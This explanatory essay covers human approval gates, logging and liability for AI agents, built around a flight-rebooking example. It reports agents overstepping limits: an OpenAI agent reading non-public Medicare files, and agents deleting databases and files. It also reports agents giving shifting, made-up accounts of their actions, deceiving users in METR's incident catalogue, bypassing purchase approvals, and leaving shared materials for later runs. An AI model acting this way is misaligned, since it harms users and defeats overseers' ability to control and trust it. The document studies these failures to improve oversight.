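An approval gate halts an action until a person confirms it. The gate protects people only if that person sees the actual action, understands its consequences and has time to refuse. There must also be no way to bypass the gate.

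Suppose the harness halts the flight agent's call to change_booking and displays this:

```
Your travel assistant wants to update your trip.
[Allow]   [Always allow]
```

The message would be identical for the 8:10 flight at $74 extra, the 10:30 at $131 and a change that also moved a colleague. The traveller has nothing on which to base a decision. "Always allow" might also remove the gate from every later trip, which the message doesn't explain. A better version would be:

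```
Move your Boston-Chicago flight?
From:        Thursday 15 October, 6:40 p.m.
To:          Friday 16 October, 8:10 a.m.
Passengers:  1 (you)
Extra cost:  $74, on your card ending 4417
You will give up your Thursday seat and may not get it back.
The airline is holding this price until 3:15 p.m.
If you do not answer, your booking will stay as it is.
[Move to Friday]   [Keep Thursday]
```

Ordinary code should fill in these details from the call's arguments and the airline's records. If the model wrote the message and had confused offer F81 with F95, it could describe the 8:10 flight while the call booked the 10:30.

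The harness may not need to ask this question, because the traveller has already agreed to a Friday morning flight for under $100 extra. If it can confirm the time, the price and that there is only one passenger, it could reasonably make the change without asking again. It should ask if the only available flight costs $120 extra or the reservation includes a second person. The traveller is also probably more likely to read the questions if there are fewer of them.

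### MCP's four tool labels

The harness needs some way to decide which calls to halt. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no labels, known as annotations, to each tool:

| Label | Assumed value if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only: the tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| Destructive: its changes do more than add something | Yes | Display a warning before the call |
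| Idempotent: repeating the call has no further effect | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| Open-world: the tool deals with outside parties | Yes | Check the reply for untrusted content |

The defaults treat an unlabelled tool as potentially harmful, so a client that followed them strictly would ask for approval before running an unlabelled search_flights, even though that tool only reads data. Model Context Protocol says that many servers have no labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

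The labels also fit some important actions badly. A server could accurately mark send_email, or a tool that places orders, as non-destructive, because neither deletes anything. A client that asks the user only before destructive calls could therefore send an email or spend money without approval. None of the four labels covers an action's cost or whether it can be reversed.

The maintainers call the labels hints, which help a client make a decision, as distinct from contracts, which enforce one. They argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool. For the flight agent, a note that change_booking never charges more than $100 is a hint, while a token that makes the airline refuse any larger charge is a contract.

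This distinction dates from the original review of the labels, when Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, clients must distrust labels from untrusted servers but can decide how much weight to give the rest. In practice, most clients trust a server once it is installed. If a traveller installs a badly labelled server, the client may therefore skip a confirmation without the traveller realising it.

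The maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents often see confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, isolated environments where mistakes do little damage. Sandboxing works well for code, but a flight agent has to change the airline's real booking system.

### How a service pauses a call

The external service usually has the best information about what a call will do, so it can be the right party to ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how a server can request information from a user in the middle of a call. For change_booking, it works like this:

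1. The client calls change_booking with offer F81.
2. The airline's server leaves the booking alone and returns a question, with a token that only the server needs to read.
3. The client displays the question and identifies the server that sent it.
4. The traveller accepts, declines or cancels.
5. The client repeats the call with the traveller's response and the token. The server then makes the change or leaves the booking as it is.

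The question might look like this:

```json
{"method": "elicitation/create",
 "params": {
   "mode": "form",
   "message": "Move 1 passenger from Thu 15 Oct 18:40 to Fri 16 Oct 08:10 for $74?",
   "requestedSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "confirm": {"type": "boolean", "default": false}},
     "required": ["confirm"]}}}
```

Closing the window counts as cancelling, not declining, so the server might send the request again later. Neither response permits the change. Clients that support default values should fill them in before displaying the form, so if the airline had set "confirm" to true by default, the traveller would have seen the box already ticked.

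Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the protocol's Python toolkit, explains how the toolkit's standard server protects an approval. The server ties the token to the tool and its arguments, so a client cannot use approval of F81 to book F95. It also ties the answer to the exact question. If the extra cost rises from $74 to $91 before the traveller answers, the question has changed and the server has to ask again. If the price keeps changing, the server could keep asking until the client gives up, by default after ten rounds. Holding the fare before asking avoids this.

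By default, each round expires after ten minutes. A traveller who spends 20 minutes in a meeting would have to start the change again, which is inconvenient but safer than treating silence as agreement.

The server can't confirm that a person answered. Clients must let users review their answers before sending them, but a badly built client could return "accept" automatically. The toolkit guide's sample client does this, with a fixed answer, to keep the example short. If a developer copied it without adding a user interface, the client would approve requests without asking the user.

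For payments and passwords, servers must send the user to a web page instead of using a form inside the client. The client shows the page's domain and asks for permission to open it. "Accept" means only that the user agreed to visit the page, so the server has to check whether they completed the process there. This lets an airline, for example, get the traveller's confirmation directly, though an agent that controls the traveller's logged-in browser might still be able to press the confirmation button.

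Some clients can't display questions. *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (Cloudflare, 2026) explains that an agent built with Cloudflare's software declares support for these requests only if the developer has written code to handle them. Otherwise, the server uses its fallback. For change_booking, the fallback should be to refuse the call and perhaps provide a link to the airline's website. If the server made the change anyway, developers could bypass the approval step by leaving out support for these requests.

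Anthropic made elicitation generally available in Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 November 2026. According to Diario TI, the release covered the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, with Team and Enterprise to follow. An October beta had covered only parts of Claude Code. ITmedia reported that Anthropic intends the feature for actions such as spending money or deleting data.

Supabase, Railway and GitHub were already using it at the November release. Railway's use of it would not have saved the PocketOS database, because a question in the MCP server protects only the calls that pass through that server, and the agent that deleted the database sent its command directly to Railway's API.

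### Two approvals that failed in 2026

Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, used an agent from the start-up Instinct for shopping, flights and taxis. After she returned a swimsuit, she asked the agent for alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve its choice, a bikini. She told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a story carried by Mint, that she never approved the purchase but received a confirmation email anyway. She couldn't cancel the order.

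Benning said that Instinct sends an approval link for anything bought with a credit card, but that this purchase used store credit and "was able to bypass the approval link". If so, she saw the proposed purchase and had time to refuse it, but it could go through without her approval. Instinct should have required approval in the tool that places orders, which would have covered store credit, gift cards and loyalty points as well as credit cards.

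Even that gate would have missed another of the agent's mistakes, a restaurant booking that required no payment. On a trip to New York, Benning let the agent handle dinner reservations, and it booked a table for an evening when she had other plans. She had to have the agent cancel and ask for a no-show fee of $50 a head to be waived, and the restaurant agreed.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, found that Meta's Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. Mint reported that Robb had chosen "Always" in a permission setting but thought Muse would still ask him about individual offers. As a result, Muse accepted the offer before he saw it.

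Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that it would make the permission prompt clearer. Both statements are consistent with the software having done what the setting allowed. Robb had permitted a type of action before anyone had named a price or needed his address, so his click was weak evidence that he agreed to this sale.

Advance permission doesn't have to be this open-ended. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a feature, added to its browser agent in November 2025, that lets a user approve a plan once. The agent works within that plan without further questions until it finishes. For the keyboard, a plan might permit offers of $580 or more for one day but require a separate confirmation before anyone gets the address. The user would need to see those limits, and software outside the model would have to enforce them.

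### Do people stop checking?

Users of Claude Code can approve each action or let the agent run without asking, and they more often let it run as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from a 2026 Anthropic study that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used Claude Code for roughly 750 sessions.

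Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which the Greek Courier reprinted from Anthropic. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

One interpretation is that people get tired of confirmations and stop checking. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that they move from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* supports this view, reporting that experienced users interrupted more when something seemed unusual. The Decoder considered the difference small, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

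The increase in interruptions is only modest evidence of better monitoring. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, but a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop it. More automatic approval could therefore produce more interruptions even if users paid no more attention. An uninterrupted turn could mean either that the agent was doing well or that nobody was watching.

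The comparison between new and experienced users has other problems. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting. People who complete 750 sessions are also likely to be unusually enthusiastic or skilled. Some may have started monitoring carefully while others stopped looking, and an average doesn't separate the two groups.

Approval rates alone wouldn't settle the question either. If an agent proposes 98 good actions and two bad ones, an attentive person approves 98 and someone who clicks without reading approves 100. A controlled experiment would need to include deliberate errors. Researchers could ask people to book a flight for less than $100 extra, show them either five or 50 routine confirmations, and then have the agent propose the 10:30 flight at $131 extra. If the people who saw 50 accepted it more often, that would be direct evidence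 of approval fatigue. Anthropic's data come from ordinary use and contain no such test, so they don't establish that fatigue caused the change.

Even if experienced programmers monitor well, their habits may not suit other tasks. Digital Watch reports that the top users let Claude Code work for more than 40 minutes at a time. A programmer can often notice a poor edit in that time and restore the earlier version. The flight agent's change_booking call may finish in a second, too quickly to interrupt. It makes sense to monitor the searches and require approval for a booking that falls outside the traveller's limits.

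The model can also ask for help. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it on complex tasks. This can save a user from watching every step, but it depends on the model detecting that something is unclear. For example, a model that wrongly treats F95 as the right flight would probably not ask about it.

### What a log needs

If oversight before and during a run fails, someone has to reconstruct the action from records. A log of the flight request should contain at least the following:

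| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The original request and its source | The traveller's exact words, account and time |
| The system that carried it out | The run number and the versions of the model, harness and tool descriptions |
| The limits taken from the request | One flight, Friday morning, under $100 extra |
| Each tool call and reply | The call with F81 and the airline's confirmation number |
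| Each check and approval | The $74 comparison, the message displayed, the answer and its time |
| The final state | A fresh get_booking reply that shows Friday at 8:10 |

The harness should write these entries as events happen, rather than let the model choose what to include. It should omit passwords and access tokens, because investigators rarely need them and anyone who stole the log could use them. The company also has to decide how long to keep the log, since a complete record of a mailbox agent's actions could contain much of the mailbox.

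One company's log is often not enough to establish whether a person approved an agent's action. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), Aashis Luitel describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

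Luitel proposes five requirements for making that connection. A record must tie the user's account to a specific agent, task and time, and it must include the limits for that task. The companies must be able to link their records of the transaction, and the system must check the limits before each action. Investigators must also be able to detect later changes to the records. In Luitel's doctoral research on data breaches, one organisation's history could split into several incomplete ones when its identifiers changed between records. Including the airline confirmation number in both companies' logs helps keep the flight's records from splitting in the same way.

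A common way to detect alterations is to calculate a fingerprint for each log entry from its contents and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. Someone who altered the approval message would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. If the airline had already received a copy of the latest one, the change would be obvious. This protects an entry after the harness has written it, but the harness could still record something false.

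### The 72-egg order

An agent's own account of its actions is no substitute for a log. In November 2026, Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, received 72 eggs he had not requested. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange Smith posted, in which his shopping agent confirmed that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart but could not explain the number or find any note about it.

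The agent then suggested that it had misread the eggs line in a photograph of Smith's shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent said it had added the eggs "without any reason". Its account changed to fit each new fact Smith supplied.

These answers, like the PocketOS agent's confession, may have been only plausible guesses. A language model doesn't normally keep a record of the calculation that led to a tool call, so when a user asks for a reason, it generates a new explanation from the text it has at that point.

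The shop's order record is evidence that someone bought four cartons of eggs. To find out how the eggs got into the cart, an investigator would need the photograph as the model received it, the shop's replies and the tool call that added the eggs. The shop might have suggested them, or the agent might have copied them from an earlier order. If neither happened, the developer could run the same model on the same input 100 times. If it added eggs in 30 of those runs, that would suggest a repeatable fault. If it never added them, the cause would remain uncertain.

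Smith may also have had a chance to stop the order. The agent's first message referred to "the cart you checked out", which suggests that he completed the purchase himself. If so, he approved 72 eggs without noticing them, perhaps because they were one line in a long grocery order. An approval message could have separately shown any item in the cart that was not on the list.

### Who bears the loss

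If the flight agent books the 10:30 at $131 extra, the traveller may have to pay even though the request set a $100 limit. Kiplinger compares an agent to someone who borrows the customer's credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the payment as authorised by the customer. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks take the same view of AI agents. Nametag would benefit from more identity checks, but his description fits Wells Fargo's policy of leaving the risk with the customer.

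Under US rules on electronic transfers, if a customer gives someone a card or password, the bank can generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. The usual fraud protections still apply if a thief uses a stolen card number. It is less clear how a rule written for people applies to software that misunderstands an instruction.

Kiplinger identifies American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI agents. For other accounts, it advises giving the agent read-only access or a separate checking account with a small balance. A separate account limits the loss without requiring anyone to prove what the agent was supposed to do, but it can't prevent a bad sale or an unwanted restaurant booking.

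Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, is meant to provide better evidence for such disputes through digitally signed statements called mandates. Users can sign the exact purchase if they are present, or sign the conditions beforehand if they will be away. According to Fortune, the resulting records can show what information each participant had during a transaction.

If the signed statement included the $100 limit and the agent paid $131, the statement would be strong evidence for the traveller. But a signed statement could still differ from what the traveller wanted. If software left out the limit when it converted the request, and the traveller signed without noticing, the statement would support the airline. The protocol can preserve evidence of either mistake, but who must give the money back depends on card rules, contracts and the law.

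US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would generally require agents to keep real-time records of their actions when they act for users under documented, limited and revocable authority. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that authority. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the request to the final outcome across every company involved.

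The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts, provided the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A traveller therefore can't get out of a new fare just because a program accepted it.

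The traveller could argue that the agent stopped acting for them when it broke an explicit price limit. The airline could reply that it received a valid login and had no way to learn of the limit. The traveller's argument would be stronger if the airline's system had received "under $100 extra" and ignored it.

Under the state act, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system may also be able to undo the transaction if the system offered no chance to correct it. They must act promptly and not keep the benefit. This might help a traveller who clicked the wrong flight on an airline's website, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the traveller's own agent. A confirmation page can weaken the traveller's case by providing a chance to correct the error, so companies have a legal reason to add approvals, even badly written ones.

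*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early dispute about an AI system's mistake, came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The case concerned bereavement fares, the discounts some airlines offer after a death in the family. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

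Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He also decided that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

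The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that relying on that information was reasonable and caused a loss. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today called the decision a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but noted that it did not come from a court.

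The reasoning would apply most easily to an agent that the airline runs. If its rebook_trip service quoted $74 for a change and then charged $131, the airline would have difficulty blaming the model. The reasoning applies less easily to the traveller's own agent, because the airline neither built it nor gave the false information. The traveller might have a claim against the agent's developer, depending on what the developer promised and what its terms exclude.

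Air Canada also argued that its contract terms excluded Moffatt's refund, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted term could protect a company from its chatbot's mistakes.

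## Does limiting an agent to one task limit the harm?

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt more than a year after the chatbot's mistake. It would be better to limit the damage beforehand. A single-task agent seems to come with a limit, because it stops when its task is finished, while a standing agent keeps going. The argument that this makes it safer has four premises:

1. The agent's goal ends with the task.
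2. Nothing carries over from one run to the next.
3. The agent uses only the means that the task needs.
4. A person sees the result before anything further happens.

If all four are true, no run can do more harm than its task allows. The worst the flight agent could do is put the traveller on the wrong flight and send a misleading email, and the traveller would find out before anyone acted on either.

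An agent limited to one task could still do a lot of harm. "Remove the customers who have closed their accounts" is a single task with a clear end, but it needs a tool that deletes records, and one wrong condition could delete every customer's record. Tasks are also getting larger. METR's time horizons suggest that one software request can now replace a day or two of skilled work.

### Tools, genies and bounded services

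Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about the dangers of very powerful AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes him as saying that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely outcomes and other actions that score well.

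The same post describes a hypothetical AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans: kill all humans or cure all diseases. A person who read both would know which to reject, but an agent might carry out whichever scored higher.

Karnofsky's own example was Google Maps. In the passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he calls it far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, yet it has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought nearly all software could work this way, and predicted that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of thinking.)

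Given the flight request, a tool would list the 8:10 at $74 extra and the 10:30 at $131 extra, then stop. Karnofsky's safety argument therefore depends on a person acting on the output. It doesn't cover the flight agent, which does only one task but still counts as an agent by his definitions.

The "genie" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is closer to the flight agent. It receives a command, carries it out and then waits for the next one. Bostrom contrasts it with an "oracle", which only answers questions, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad, long-lasting goals without waiting for commands.

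In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers usually pictured advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. He proposed thinking of it as a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded time and resources. For example, a translation service needs no goal that continues after the document is translated. Together, many such services could do almost everything people want from a very capable AI, without any of them needing lasting goals of its own.

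All three writers discussed systems far more capable than people. A flight agent is much less dangerous, and engineers can inspect and restrict it in ways that might fail against a superintelligence. But the argument has the same structure, and several of the objections are the same.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that a tool AI would not be trivial to build and that developers would not obviously choose to build one. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that developers would have strong reasons to build agents instead. Agents can act without waiting for a person, so companies that use them should outcompete companies that use tools. Gwern also argued that agency makes a system better at learning and reasoning, because an agent can choose which data to examine, how long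 to work on a problem and when to use outside software.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a separate argument that doesn't depend on competition between companies. Suppose an AI tool has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else available, so the best plan may be to let the tool carry out the work. This argument applies to tools that search very broadly for plans, not to something like a flight search, which has no way to propose that the airline give it more authority.

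Events since 2016 fit the economic part of Gwern's argument fairly well. ChatGPT's first browser could only fetch pages, but by early 2026 tools that take actions accounted for most of the downloads in Stein's census. It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. Without change_booking and send_email in its tool list, the flight agent would be one of Karnofsky's tools, and a programmer could put them back in a minute.

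But companies also face pressure to limit agents. United and several large banks have refused outside agents, and Anthropic advises developers to use a fixed workflow where the steps are predictable. Where mistakes are expensive and someone can make the developer pay for them, a company might well earn more from a tool that waits for instructions.

Bostrom had doubts about genies. An oracle can in principle be sealed off from the world except for its answers, but a genie has to act in the world to be useful. It may also follow the words of a command in a way its owner never meant. He considered a genie that predicts the outcome of a command and asks for confirmation, but noted that a sovereign could have the same feature. Waiting between commands gives little protection by itself, because the genie can do harm while carrying one out.

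### The Australian Medicare portal

The premise that the goal ends looks the safest of the four, because the harness stops the loop whatever the model might do next. Without the harness, the premise is less certain. Bostrom's example is an AI told to make a million paperclips. The AI can never completely rule out that it has fallen short, so if continuing carries no penalty, it may keep counting and acquire more resources to count with. A flight agent that rechecked the booking forever would have the same fault. A limit of ten steps would fix that, but it would not restrict what the agent does in those steps.

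In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) attributes this account to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

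According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told the agency responsible that the model had read parts of internal files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

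The task had a natural end, and as far as OpenAI could tell, the agent did nothing more on the portal after that. The agent's goal was limited, as the argument requires, but its means were not. Researching public spending did not require non-public files or writing a file to a government server. A goal can encourage this kind of overreach, because a model that has to produce an answer may treat getting past blocked access as another step in the search.

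This incident was unusual because the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach happened while it was evaluating an unreleased model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". The case shows that an agent with a modest research task can exceed its mandate, but a single incident can't show how often released agents do so.

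The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese later called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, although the government has not released its full review. The indirect effects were much larger. The breach led to a taskforce and a review, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the wider activity affected at least five Australian government sites and that more than 100 organisations worldwide received notifications. The work of responding was not part of the agent's task, and most of it fell to people who had never asked an agent to do anything.

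### What later runs inherit

The bookings, files and messages that an agent leaves in other services last until someone removes them. Later runs can read them, even though the language model itself keeps nothing between runs unless the harness supplies it.

Suppose the flight agent books the 8:10 correctly but gives the departure time as 10:30 in the email. A week later, the traveller asks a different agent to arrange a taxi for each trip in the inbox. The second agent reads the email and orders a car that arrives after the flight has left. Each agent began with an empty memory and did one task. The second did what the traveller asked, and a test of either agent's memory would find nothing wrong.

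Planted instructions can spread in the same way. If an agent copies text from a malicious web page into a shared document, the text may affect any agent that later opens the document, even one that never visits the web. The later agent may also have more authority than the first.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found agents leaving accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. The messages would have stayed on the wiki even if each agent had started with an empty memory. OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

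### Changes that come before the report

The flight agent changes the booking and sends the email before the traveller receives its report. A person can review the change before it happens only if the harness or the airline requires approval.

Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on his own machine. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the agent ran the tests and then deleted data from his live database while cleaning up. The project's test settings pointed to the live database by mistake, so a careless human might have done the same. In another entry, a user named Shumer stopped an agent that was deleting his files, but it had already removed many of them. OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

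An agent's output often goes straight to another program. An airline's confirmation, for example, might go to a calendar, an expense system and a hotel's booking service, each of which acts on it within seconds. If the request also came from a program, there may be no person to read the agent's report.

The premise is even harder to satisfy when there are many runs. By the time OpenAI found the Medicare incident, the agent's run was long over, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian agency could have stopped it. OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of what it called "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

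### METR's collection of incidents

Individual cases don't show how often agents exceed their tasks. The largest organised set of examples is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR began it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

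| Source of the incidents | Number | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 | The most interesting, after a quick review of cheating attempts |
| Anthropic's published safety reports | 21 | Every case with enough detail that an AI agent's search turned up |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

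METR (2026) scored each incident for overreach and deception. It defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and deception as the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. The model Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the scoring and was also the agent in at least seven of the incidents.

Twenty-five incidents combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A person who sees the result may therefore miss the problem, because the result itself may be misleading. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, a case in which an agent did erase the evidence would have been much less likely to enter the collection.

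We can't calculate a rate from the 44 incidents because nobody knows how many runs could have produced an incident in the public cases. METR also left many cases out on purpose. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only 18 incidents from them. The 44 include 21 incidents from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, but this difference may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

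The total is also a poor guide to change over time. OpenAI's agents attacked the technology firm Hugging Face in July, but the total was still 44 when The Decoder later published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR was calling for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Such tracking could eventually supply the missing denominator.

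The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test recorded 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. This is not a rate for everyday use, because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber-safety filters and given the agents live internet access. Also, nine of the ten runs with out-of-scope actions used the same model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### Making the premises true by construction

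A defender of the argument can accept all these cases and reply that they involve agents with too much freedom. On this view, the premises describe how to build a safe single-task agent, and developers shouldn't expect them to come true by themselves. Four safeguards do most of the work:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it costs | In the flight request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The agent's access ends at a fixed time | Slow tasks fail partway | Access ends after 15 minutes, so a traveller who takes 20 to consider the $120 flight must sign in again |
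| Fresh environment | The agent brings no files or memory from earlier runs | The agent forgets preferences and unfinished work | The agent has no record that the traveller dislikes early flights |
| Spending cap | Charges stay below a fixed sum | The cap also blocks good purchases just above it | A single-use card limited to $99.99 refuses the 10:30 flight at $131 |
| Narrow tools | The agent can take only the actions the task needs | The agent can't respond to surprises | A tool that only moves the Thursday flight is useless if the airline has cancelled it and owes the traveller a refund |

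These limits work best when software outside the model enforces them, as the card network does with the spending cap.

The safeguards can interfere with recovery after a fault. If access expires just after a change_booking call times out, the harness can no longer call get_booking to find out whether the change went through. The permission to read the booking should therefore last longer than the permission to change it. If the developer deletes the environment after a crash, the saved idempotency key is lost too, and a retry could charge the traveller twice. The developer needs to store the key and the log somewhere that outlasts the run.

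A spending cap limits only how much money the agent can spend, so the traveller's $99.99 card does not protect frequent-flyer miles, a passport number or the Thursday seat. A cap on each run also doesn't limit the total across runs. If 10,000 travellers use the flight agent in a day, a limit of $100 each still allows $1 million in wrong charges. The runs probably would not all go wrong by chance, but they share the same model, harness and tool descriptions, so a faulty update could affect every traveller at once.

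The company could also cap the total daily cost of changes across all customers. Suppose it normally makes 200 changes a day at an average of $70, or $14,000 in total, and sets the cap at $20,000. This would stop a runaway fault fairly early. But during a snowstorm, 1,000 people might want to move their flights, at a total cost of $70,000, and the cap would prevent the agent from helping most of them. A person could raise the cap if someone on duty can tell that the extra changes are due to a storm and not a fault.

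Narrow tools are probably the most useful of the four, but their limits have to match the specific danger. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the list could reasonably have included the portal as a source of public statistics. A tool that could only download published tables probably would have prevented it, though researchers would then have to fetch unusual tables, or tables published in unexpected places, themselves.

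For a task that only involves reading, these safeguards can make the argument nearly sound. If the traveller wants a comparison of Friday fares, the developer can give the agent one search tool and no login, and delete its environment afterwards. The comparison may be wrong, but little else can go wrong, and the traveller reads it before buying anything. Such an agent is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, though it runs in a loop. The drawback is that the traveller has to make the change and might lose the $74 offer in the meantime.

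The whole rebooking request can't meet the same standard. A fresh environment clears the agent's files but doesn't undo changes to the airline's records, which the traveller wants to keep. Expiring access, a card limit and a tool restricted to one booking can ensure that the agent changes only that flight, for less than $100, within 15 minutes. These limits can't retrieve the email or make a wrong booking reversible. To undo a wrong booking, the traveller depends on the airline's cancellation rules and on someone checking the booking soon enough to use them.

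Competitors can also attract users by removing any of these safeguards. An agent that remembers preferences, keeps its access and can deal with a cancelled flight will be more pleasant to use than one that can't, which is Gwern's argument applied to limits. External services can resist this pressure better than agent developers can. If the airline issued only tokens that covered one booking and expired within the hour, no developer could win customers by promising broader access, unless travellers went back to handing over their passwords.
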